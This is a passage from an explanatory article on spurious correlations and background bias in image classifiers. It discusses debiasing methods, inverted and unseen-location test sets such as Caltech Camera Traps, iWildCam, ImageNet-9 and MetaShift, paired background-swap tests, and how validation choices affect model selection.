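One of the methods, rebalancing, repeats minority images until all groups are equally common. Most of the others are forms of feature disentanglement, which tries to separate the information about the label from the information about the spurious attribute. The network summarises each image in four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the attribute. Training then minimises

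classification loss + λ × (statistical dependence between the two pairs of numbers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried three measures of dependence: distance correlation (dCor), an estimate of mutual information made by a second network (MINE), and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The adversarial method has no split. It trains a second classifier to detect the attribute from the network's features, and adjusts the features until that classifier fails.

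Each cell below gives the AUC, in percent, on the original, balanced and inverted sets, in that order. With a 95% correlation in the original set, a classifier that used only the spurious attribute would have AUCs of 95, 50 and 5.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
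| Adversarial | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
| dCor | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| dCor + rebalancing | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| MINE | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| MMD | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
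| MMD + rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |

The AUC of 46 on the inverted X-rays has the same explanation as the low trap-set scores. The AUC of 79 on the balanced set shows that the network had learned something about effusions, but on the inverted set the patient's sex shifted its predictions just as strongly in the wrong direction.

In this benchmark, "original" instead means the test set that came with each dataset. That set does not have the 95% correlation, and the original retinal scans have no artificial noise, so the table lacks a score on data like the training data. An earlier study from the same group, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), includes such a score, from held-out X-rays with the full training correlation. Standard training scored 98.5 on those X-rays, 80.5 on the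 balanced set and 45.8 on the inverted one, while MINE scored 93.8, 92.4 and 87.7. Testing only on X-rays with the training correlation would have favored standard training by almost five points, even though MINE scored 42 points higher on the inverted set.

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with disentanglement, but the evidence for this is uneven. On the inverted retinal scans, dCor with rebalancing scored 98 with almost no spread between the five models, compared with 90 ± 9 for rebalancing alone. On the inverted X-rays, the two scored nearly the same, at 85 ± 4 and 84 ± 5. MINE needed no rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for dCor with rebalancing.

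The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was in the training data. On the digits, no method helped much until the correlation passed 85%, and on the retinal scans the gains appeared at around 90%. On the X-rays, several methods helped between 70% and 85%.

Müller and Berens also checked whether the two numbers meant for the label still encoded the spurious attribute. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could recover stroke thickness from them 84% of the time, although the AUC on the inverted digits was 97. A network can evidently encode an attribute without relying on it much, and test scores measure only the reliance.

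### A classifier that has learned the reverse rule

A high score on an inverted set doesn't prove that a classifier ignores the background. The rule "grass means camel, sand means cow" scores 5% on the original set, 50% on the balanced set and 95% on the inverted set, the same as the recogniser on that last set. Standard training would not produce this rule, because it misclassifies about 95% of the training images. But a debiasing method that overcorrects for the usual pairing might produce it, as might a researcher who designs a method around the test set.

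In visual question answering, a program answers written questions about pictures. One benchmark for this task, VQA-CP, has a test set that roughly inverts the training set's link between a question's first words and its answer. For *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture and answers at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.3% of the yes/no test questions right, compared with 72.8% for the best published method in their comparison. On questions held out from the training set, it got only 55.4% right.

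They also blocked the top-ranked answer of an ordinary trained network. This raised its accuracy on yes/no questions in the test set from 43.0% to 82.4%, without improving its understanding of pictures, and lowered its accuracy on those in the held-out training questions from 79.5% to 44.1%.

Image classifiers can overshoot too, though the known example is milder. Sagawa and colleagues used a setting that makes training focus more on small groups. When they set it too high on Waterbirds, the classifier did better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land. In the medical benchmark, a higher score on the inverted set than on the balanced one would suggest overshooting. Only the two versions of MINE on the digits scored this way, and their margins of one or two points are no larger than the spread between models.

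The simplest safeguard is to also test the same trained model on an original test set. Teney and colleagues stress using the same model because most work on VQA-CP retrained the model on a more balanced dataset before measuring its ordinary accuracy, which hid the drop in that accuracy. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, reports both scores for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for rules that hold across several training environments. Compared with standard training, the method gained 6.9 to 58.1 points on test data with the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, far less than a model that had fully reversed the shortcut would have lost.

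A balanced set also detects the reverse rule, since either background rule scores 50% on it. However, a classifier that is right about 80% of the images on each kind of background gets the same score as one that is right about every image on the usual backgrounds and 60% of the rest. Lee and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2um / (u + m), and use it to choose between models. It is 80% for the first classifier, 75% for the second and zero for both background rules.

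Another option is to test at more than three correlation strengths. In one experiment, *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) uses a training correlation of 0.99 and six test correlations from 0 to −0.99, where 0 means balanced. If the test sets are all mixtures of the same four groups, the extra ones add no information about average accuracy, because u and m already determine the score at every value of r. Teney and colleagues recommend varying the type of shift as well as its size. This adds information, because a classifier's accuracy on cows and camels on grass and sand doesn't determine its accuracy on cows on snow.

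## Test sets from places the model has not seen

Suppose the training images have only grass and sand backgrounds, and sand usually appears with an animal other than a cow. A test image of a cow on sand then has a background that the classifier associates with the wrong animal, while a cow on snow has a background that it associates with no animal. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first case correlation shift, where familiar backgrounds go with different labels in the test set, and the second diversity shift, where the test set has backgrounds that training lacked.

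They define both as quantities between 0 and 1. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the type of ground, let p stand for probabilities in the training set and q for those in the test set. With a few distinct types of ground, their integrals become sums:

diversity shift = ½ · Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over the values of z that occur in only one of the two sets

correlation shift = ½ · Σ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ over labels y of |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over the values of z that occur in both

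For the cows and camels, with a correlation strength of 95% in training, this gives:

| Test set | Correlation shift | Diversity shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0 |
| Inverted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Every animal on snow | 0 | 1 |

A classifier can do well under one shift and fail under the other. Suppose it gives one point to the animal whose shape it detects and two points to the animal that usually stands on that ground. A cow on sand gets one point for "cow" and two for "camel", so the classifier is wrong. Snow adds no points, so the classifier relies on shape alone and is right. It would score 100% on the snow set and 5% on the inverted set. Bissoto and colleagues (2023) found much the same effect in real networks when they added coloured squares to photographs, and a similar pattern with skin lesion images from outside collections.

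A classifier can also do well on an inverted test set but fail in conditions it hasn't seen. If it is trained on equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, the background doesn't help it tell them apart, so inverting the backgrounds doesn't lower its accuracy. But it may have learned to pick out animals as dark shapes on a sunlit surface, which won't work at night.

Ye and colleagues compared 15 training methods with standard training on four datasets where diversity shift dominates and three where correlation shift does. None of the methods beat standard training on both groups of datasets. For example, VREx scored 56.3% on coloured digits whose link between colour and label reverses in the test set, while standard training scored 29.9%. On Terra Incognita, a benchmark of wildlife photographs from different camera locations, VREx scored 40.7% and standard training 42.6%. The overall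 ranking is crude because it counts a win whenever a method's score lies above standard training's error bar, which on one dataset meant a margin of 0.1 points. On CelebA, no method beat standard training by more than 0.3 points.

### The Caltech Camera Traps split

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or movement triggers it. Nobody frames the shot, and the background at each location changes little, so holding out a location also holds out its background. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations, each labelled with one of 15 kinds of animal or as empty. They divided them as follows:

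1. All 20 locations are in the American Southwest. The species and plants are therefore much the same everywhere, and the test is about new backgrounds instead of new animals.
2. Nine locations, chosen at random, supply 23,275 images for unseen-location testing. With nine, a single odd camera can't decide the result.
3. One more location supplies 1,725 images for unseen-location validation, so that the researchers can choose when to stop training without looking at the test locations. (They also kept a version of each model chosen on seen locations, and which of the two a paper reports matters.)
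4. At the other ten locations, images from odd days are for testing and images from even days are for training and validation. The researchers found that cutting the data at a single date put different vegetation and different mixes of species on the two sides. Alternating the days spreads the seasons evenly, so the seen-location score doesn't also measure a change of season.
5. Training and validation images from the even days never come from the same sequence. The cameras take up to five frames per trigger, about a second apart, so a shared sequence would put near-copies of training images into the validation set.

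This leaves 13,553 images for training and 3,484 for seen-location validation. The paper lists the validation share of the even-day images as 5%, but its counts give 20%.

The researchers trained Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, once on full images and once on animals cropped out along boxes that people had drawn. These are its error rates without the empty images:

| Input | Seen locations | Unseen locations | Increase |
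|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Full images, most confident frame of each sequence | 17.7% | 34.53% | 95% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped animals, most confident frame of each sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |

Requiring the network to recognise empty images as well made little difference, with errors of 20.83% and 41.08%.

### Why cropping does not close the gap

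Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error rate for cropped animals is still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. This suggests that background is not the only reason for the errors at new locations. Cropping does shrink the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but this reduction doesn't measure the share due to background, because cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it, which helps at every location. A rectangular crop also keeps some of the ground around the animal.

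A change of location affects more than the background. Some of the cameras use infrared at night and others use a white flash, and cropping the images does not remove that difference. Cameras also stand at different heights and distances, so they show animals from different angles. In one sequence from an unseen location, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84. The individual animals may matter too, since a coyote that passes the same camera every night would appear in both the training set and the seen-location test set.

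Species frequencies are hard to rule out as a cause of the gap between seen and unseen locations. Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, and concluded that it probably doesn't explain the gap. This addresses the concern that the unseen locations had more of the difficult species, but each location still has its own mix. If most of the animals at one camera are opossums, "opossum" is a good guess for a blurred shape in front of that camera's bushes, and the network loses this help at a new camera. This is background bias by the definition used here, although using context this way is sensible at the old camera.

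*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for detecting British mammals, says the 2018 result shows that a network learns to associate species with the scenery and lighting of particular cameras rather than with the animals. The results for cropped animals don't fully support this reading, because the network still named 80% of them correctly at locations it had never seen.

More training data can compensate, but Beery and colleagues estimated that the network needed 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at unseen locations as it did with 500 at seen ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from lines that fit the individual species loosely (the average r² was 0.26). Performance dropped less at unseen locations when the task was to find animals rather than name them. A detector, which draws a box around each animal, had a mean average precision (a score for how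 well the boxes match) of 77.1 at seen locations and 70.2 at unseen ones. Using the most confident frame of each sequence made the scores nearly equal, at 84.8 and 84.1.

### The iWildCam splits

The iWildCam competitions applied the same idea to many more cameras. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that all four competitions from 2018 to 2021 kept the test cameras' images out of the training set. The 2021 edition has 203,314 training images from 323 locations and 60,214 test images from 91 others, across 12 countries. A new location can therefore bring different species as well as a different background. Some species appear only in the training set. The organisers removed test images of species that appear only in the test set, but a classifier used in a new country could encounter species it was not trained on.

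Researchers often use a version of the 2020 data from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and use. *WILDS* (2020) first assigns locations at random to unseen-location validation, unseen-location testing or neither, then divides the remaining locations' images by date into training, validation and test sets. If a location has so few dates that none fall into the training set, all its images are moved to that set so that the "seen" test includes no unseen cameras. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports about 130,000 training photographs from 243 cameras, with 32 other cameras for validation and 48 for testing. The main score is macro-F1, which gives a rare species as much weight as a common one.

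Progress on iWildCam is difficult to measure because the name covers several tests. The 2020 competition was scored on average accuracy, WILDS uses macro-F1, and the 2021 competition was scored on errors in counting animals. The split can also be unclear. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports 323 training and 91 test locations for what it calls WILDS-iWildCam, but those are the numbers for the 2021 competition.

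Networks that do better at familiar cameras usually do better at new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two scores on the WILDS version and, after rescaling them, found a roughly straight-line relationship. It was fairly tight for 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet (R² = 0.88) and looser for 63 trained from scratch (R² = 0.54). Networks can follow this line and still score lower at new cameras. The relationship does not hold in some other datasets. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one.

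Results from outside the benchmark suggest that the gap persists but varies a lot. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* cites a model trained on American images whose accuracy dropped to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species, and a study in Gabon by Whytock and colleagues in which a model reached 90% at 227 cameras held out from training. None of these scores isolates the effect of the background. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists lighting and camera angle, as well as background, among the differences between iWildCam's cameras.

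### Unseen contexts in MetaShift and NICO++

Ordinary photographs have no camera locations, so MetaShift and NICO++ divide them by context, meaning an object, setting or condition that appears with the animal. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, give these counts for MetaShift's cats and dogs:

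| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on sofas | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats on beds | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with benches | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs with bikes | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats with shelves | 0 | 34 | 201 |
| Dogs with shelves | 0 | 47 | 259 |
| All images | 1,123 | 81 | 460 |

Testing on shelves can involve both a diversity shift and a correlation shift. Shelves are new, but they are mostly indoors, like the sofas and beds seen with cats in training, whereas the benches and bikes seen with dogs are mostly outdoors. A network that has learned "indoors means cat" would label every dog by a shelf as a cat, which is a failure under correlation shift. Whether a background counts as new therefore depends on how finely we describe it. The test set can't show which description matches what the network learned, since it has no dogs outdoors or cats on sofas to compare with.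 Worst-group accuracy here is the lower of the accuracies on cats and dogs.

The validation set has only 81 images. A single cat changes the accuracy on cats by almost three percentage points, and for a network that classifies about 80% of them correctly, the standard error is 6.9 points. A developer who uses this set to choose between two versions may well be choosing by luck. The test set is better, with standard errors of 2.5 to 2.8 points at the same accuracy, but it still can't separate the leading methods. Yadav and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 81.7% for their method, which trains on the same animals with newly generated backgrounds, while Luo and colleagues report 79.1% for SAGE. That is a difference of five to seven photographs. The two papers may also have used different training data, since Luo and colleagues count 1,024 training images.

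Yadav and colleagues used the fox and wolf images from NICO++. The 2,006 training images show both animals on grass, outdoors, on rock and in water, while the 115 validation and 649 test images show them in "autumn" and "dim" contexts. Context only weakly predicts the animal in the training images. Guessing the more common animal for each context would be right 63% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "wolf". This split is therefore closer than MetaShift to a pure diversity shift. However, "dim" describes the light and "autumn" the season, so a low score may have little to do with the background. Unsurprisingly, Group DRO, which targets the worst group, gained 21 points over standard training on Waterbirds but only one on NICO++.

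In both datasets, the validation images show the same contexts as the test images, so the test contexts are absent from training but present during model selection. To avoid leakage, Yadav and colleagues left autumn and dim scenes out of the backgrounds they generated for training, but their validation set contains both.

### Keeping near-duplicates together

Leakage can also happen when photographs are assigned to the splits individually. Suppose a camera takes three frames of a passing deer, and a developer assigns each frame independently at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. For any test frame, the probability that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The network can then classify the test frame correctly by memorising a near-identical training frame, even if it cannot recognise another deer at the same camera.

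Miller and colleagues report that this happened in the first release of the WILDS version of iWildCam, where the training set and the seen-camera test set shared sequences. The second release removed the overlap, though some near-duplicates remain. They are hard to avoid at a fixed camera, because about half the images are empty and empty images of the same scene look much the same from day to day. This kind of leakage raises the score at seen cameras but not at unseen ones, so it exaggerates the drop between them.

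The remedy is to split by whole units, such as sequences, cameras or patients, and keep every image from one unit in the same set. Which unit to use depends on what the score should describe:

| Unit kept together | What the test score describes |
|---|---|
| Sequence | New visits by animals to known cameras |
| Camera location | New places |
| Patient | New patients at known hospitals |
| Hospital | New hospitals |

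Slices from one patient's scan share that patient's anatomy and usually the scanner, so splitting them at random has the same effect as splitting the deer's three frames. Keeping each patient's slices in the same split prevents this. But to test whether a classifier relies on marks that one hospital's equipment leaves on every image, the test images must come from a hospital that is not in the training data.

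Larger units make the test more demanding but less precise, because a classifier tends to get images from the same unit right or wrong together. If the 23,275 images from the nine unseen Caltech locations were independent, the standard error of the 41.04% error rate would be 0.3 points. But if the true error rate varied between locations with a standard deviation of 12 points (a modest figure, chosen for illustration), the standard error of an average over nine locations would be 12 / √9 = 4 points, however many images each location had. A gap of 22 points would still be clear, but a two-point difference between training methods could easily come from the choice of locations. For the single validation location, the standard error would be the full 12 points.

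## Test images that keep the object and change the background

A drop in accuracy at a new camera location can have several causes besides the background. A paired test rules out most of them by showing the classifier the same object on several backgrounds. If it recognises a cow on grass but not the same cow pasted onto sand, the mistake comes from either the new background or the editing.

Comparing groups of different images can't isolate the effect of the background. Photographs of cows on sand may have harsher light or show the cows from further away, and either could make the cows harder to recognise. Even in Waterbirds, where the researchers chose the scenes, each test bird appears only once, so the waterbirds on land are different birds from those on water.

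Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a classifier sees 500 cows, each on grass and on sand. It is right on both for 78% of them, only on grass for 12%, only on sand for 2% and on neither for 8%. Its accuracy is then 90% on grass and 80% on sand. If b is the share it gets right only on grass and c the share it gets right only on sand, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

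√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

which is 1.6 points for n = 500. Comparing 500 cows on grass with 500 different cows on sand would give a standard error of 2.2 points from the same number of images.

### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a paired test from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They merged 370 of its classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They kept only images in which an annotator had drawn exactly one box around an object, then cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that finds an object's outline inside a box.

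The result, ImageNet-9, has eight versions. The last two columns give the test accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the original images and one on the Mixed-Rand version.

| Version | Object | Background | Trained on Original | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut out and pasted | From a random image of the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
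| Mixed-Rand | Cut out and pasted | From a random image of a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut out and pasted | From the next class in a fixed order | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Only-FG | Cut out | Black | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with copies of the background | Unchanged | 40.5% | 14.6% |

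The main measure is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

For the network trained on original images, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy is 73.8 − 53.6 = 20.2 points. Both accuracies are measured on edited images because editing itself lowers accuracy. The network loses 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, although the background still comes from the right class. Subtracting Mixed-Rand from Original would give 32 points and count those 12 as background bias. Some of those 12 points may be due to the background, since a random "fish" background can put a river fish in the open sea, but rough edges and missing fins would also lower accuracy.

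Compared with a black background, a background of the right class adds 10.6 points and a random one takes away 9.7. If black is neutral, about half of the gap between the two comes from the right-class background helping and half from the random one hurting. Black may not be neutral, because few photographs have a black background.

Mixed-Next resembles an inverted test set and has the same weakness. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Next images scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same, because it had learned the reversed pairing of object and background.

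### What the 2020 experiments found

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 42% to 49% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Scenery accounts for only part of this accuracy. A network trained on objects against black still scored about 23% on the versions with a box in place of the object, apparently because the size of the box is a clue to the class.

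The background gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger set of images from the same nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. For ResNet-50 the two gaps were 14.3 and 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Dividing the nine classes into 144 reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more training images hardly changed it. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at classifying images that showed only the background.

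For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. If each background fooled the network on only 1% of objects, independently of the others, 200 backgrounds would still fool it on 87% of objects. But some backgrounds are far more harmful than that. The worst insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

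Xiao and colleagues estimated that the network needed the background to classify about 35% of the original images. They counted the images that it classified correctly in the original version but not in Mixed-Rand. The estimate is probably too high, because it includes images that the network got wrong after the object was badly cut out.

Training on Mixed-Rand, an early use of background replacement for debiasing, almost eliminated the gap. Accuracy rose from 53.6% to 71.5% on the Mixed-Rand test, a gain of about 18 points (the paper's text gives 17.3), and by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next, but fell by 12.7 points on original images.

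Only a small part of that fall comes from ignoring useful context. A network trained on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds still match the class, scored 75.0% on original images, already 11 points below the network trained on photographs. Randomising the class of the background lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points. The other 11 points must come from training on pasted images, or from breaking finer links between object and scene within a class.

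### Background pairings that are hard for many classifiers

A background chosen to fool one network might not fool another. Li (2026) tested this in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, using 40 ImageNet classifiers with published accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%. The images combine eight kinds of object (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) with eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). Both come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined the objects.

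The experiment had four steps:

1. Paste 100 objects of each kind onto every kind of background, which gives 64 combinations and 6,400 images.
2. Divide the classifiers into two halves with similar ImageNet accuracy.
3. With the first half, search all 40,320 ways of giving each kind of object its own background, and keep the pairing with the lowest accuracy.
4. Test the second half on this pairing and on 200 random pairings, using the same photographs and then 1,600 new ones.

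Every pairing uses the same objects and backgrounds equally often, so only their combination can change the score. The hardest pairing puts cars on clouds, buses on concrete walls, dogs on sky, trucks on sea, cats on grass, airplanes on buildings, horses on snow and trains on trees.

On the original photographs, this pairing lowered accuracy in the second half from 49.8% to 42.4%. Li does not count this as proof of transfer, because the pairing was chosen as the worst of 40,320 on those same photographs, which exaggerates the drop. After correcting for that search, the lower bound on the drop is 1.3 points, below the 3-point minimum Li had set. On the new photographs, which were not used to choose the pairing, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points.

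However, the effect is concentrated in a few combinations of object and background. On the new photographs, accuracy fell by 23 points for airplanes on buildings and by 14 points for trucks on the sea. These two combinations account for about 70% of the average drop. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining combination lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6.

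How rarely an object and a background appear together doesn't explain which combinations are hard. The sea appears in 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but a building appears in 37% of its airplane photographs. However, a distant airport terminal is different from a wall that fills the frame.

The hard pairing also did not reliably reverse the order of any of the 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably ahead over all combinations. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet generally lost the most.

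### Distance between object and scene

ImageNet-9 has backgrounds that match the object's class and backgrounds that don't, with nothing in between. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced this division with a scale. The final layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and the researchers took two classes to be close if their lists point in similar directions:

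distance between classes i and j = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Here wᵢ is the list for class i. The researchers put the distances between classes from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They then removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and pasted in objects from classes at every distance from the original object's class. The behavioural test used 260 backgrounds, 953,862 composite images and 35 models.

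All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. When shown only the background, six representative models still predicted the missing object's exact class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 13.3% of scenes.

The steady decline suggests that a benchmark's background gap depends on how different its "wrong" backgrounds are, so gaps from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Most backgrounds followed this average trend, lowering accuracy more as the distance grew, but a smaller number had the opposite effect. Natural scenes were mostly in the first group, and scenes with rooms, roads or other human surroundings were more often in the second.

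The researchers' name for the scale, "semantic distance", is also debatable. Distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's representation of the class names gave differently shaped curves. A classifier's weights may be similar for two sea animals partly because both appear in water. If so, the scale measures shared scenery as well as shared meaning, and the decline is less surprising. Bersch and colleagues found the decline again with distances from independently pretrained models, but they had used ImageNet's labels to obtain those distances too.

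### Following the background through the network

The tests described so far compare only the classifier's answers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used pairs of images to test how deep in the network the background's influence can still be removed. They left each Waterbirds bird in place and swapped its background from land to water or from water to land. They used only the pairs in which the swap lowered the originally predicted class's score by at least 0.5.

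They then ran both images through the network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the background's positions in the first image with those from the second, and let the network finish. The measure is

share of the effect removed = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score on the second image)

For example, suppose a bird's "waterbird" score is 6 on water and 2 on land. If replacing the values at some layer lowers the water score to 3, the replacement has removed (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 75% of the background's effect.

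In early layers, the replacement removed most of the effect. In later layers it stopped working, because information about the scene had reached other positions, including those of the bird. Wang and Lu call this point lock-in and define it as three consecutive layers at which the replacement removes no more than 20% of the effect.

| Dataset and network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
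|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% of the layers |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

UrbanCars images have two spurious attributes, the scene and a second object, and each matches the type of car in 95% of training images. The percentages describe only images on which the cue initially mattered. "Removal" is imprecise for the Waterbirds test because the second image's background favours the other class.

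Some background information inevitably spreads across positions, because each layer combines information from several of them. Masking the background late in the network therefore leaves much of its influence in place. A correction that Wang and Lu applied before lock-in raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 93.8%, compared with 75.8% for standard training and 91.0% for Group DRO. Unlike Group DRO, however, it needs a background mask for every test image.

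### Cut-outs, implausible scenes and imperfect masks

In all these tests, classifiers may be reacting to bad editing rather than to the new background. Li checked this by pasting each object back onto its own background. Li excluded a classifier from the main result if this changed its number of correct answers by more than eight out of 800. That left 14 of the 20 classifiers on the new photographs. With all 20 included, the drop was 6.5 points, which is close to the main result.

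However, a cut-out often keeps a thin fringe of its old surroundings. Pasting the object back doesn't test the effect of this fringe, which is invisible on the old background but conspicuous on a new one. Li therefore also trimmed one pixel from the edge of each object, which gave a drop of 6.8 points, and in a separate test blurred the edges, which gave a drop of 6.2. Both are close to the original result, so the fringe probably isn't the main cause of the drop.

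Scale and position raise a similar problem, because a truck placed on the sea at an odd angle looks unnatural for reasons besides the unusual background. Bersch and colleagues chose each object's size and position without regard to distance, and confirmed that 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's area and how close it was to the border, hardly varied with distance. When they adjusted for size, position and the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Also adjusting for contrast at the object's edge barely changed the result. About a third of the raw decline may therefore have come from the particular objects and scenes. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a mismatch in appearance, such as an object lit from the wrong side.

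An impossible scene works as well as a possible one for testing whether a classifier uses the background, provided that the editing doesn't cause the errors. But an accuracy of 43.7% on trucks at sea and airplanes against walls is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

Masks can cut off part of the object or leave part of it in the background. Xiao and colleagues removed the worst cases from the test set by hand, but not from the training set. They filled the holes left by removed objects with copied strips of background, because a generative model might restore the object, for instance by putting an insect back on a flower. Bersch and colleagues used a generative model, but supervised the filling of each image and repeated it where necessary, because automatic filling often left traces of the object. Wang and Lu inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and type of edit, and revised their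 procedure if more than five failed.

### Unedited photographs sorted by background

Researchers can avoid editing problems by sorting unedited photographs by background. CounterAnimal, which Qizhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares real photographs of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds. According to Li, it showed that photographs that are hard for one family of CLIP-like models are also hard for other CLIP-like models. This agrees with Li's finding that hard pairings of object and background transfer between classifiers, although Li tested only pasted images and makes no claim about natural ones.

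CounterAnimal uses real photographs, so the animals' edges, shadows and proportions are natural. But it shows different animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, so the images are not paired. The animals on uncommon backgrounds may be younger, further away or partly hidden, and any of these differences could explain a lower score.

One way to check whether the animals in one group are harder to recognise is to cut out the animals from both groups and test them on plain grey. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on the group with common backgrounds and 70% on the group with uncommon ones, but 80% and 75% on the same animals against grey. The second group would be about 5 points harder even without its backgrounds, so the backgrounds would account for roughly 15 of the 20 points.

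## What the validation set gives away

During training, a developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, and later keeps the one that scores best on the validation set. The mix of images in that set and the choice of metric determine which checkpoint is kept.

Suppose training on the cows and camels produces two checkpoints, A and B, with these invented accuracies:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
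| Usual backgrounds | 99% | 95% |
| Unusual backgrounds | 40% | 85% |
| Average, 5% of validation images unusual | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| Average, 50% of validation images unusual | 69.5% | 90.0% |
| Worst group | 40% | 85% |

A random split puts unusual backgrounds in about 5% of the validation images, so a developer who selects by average accuracy keeps A. B has the higher average only when the unusual share exceeds 4/49, or about 8%, where the two averages are equal. A developer who selects by worst-group accuracy keeps B whatever the share.

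The same choice can make a training method look useless. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA under three settings, using both standard training and group DRO. Each cell gives the average test accuracy, then the worst-group accuracy.

| Setting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty on large weights, 50 passes through the data | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
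| Much stronger penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Usual penalty, one pass | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

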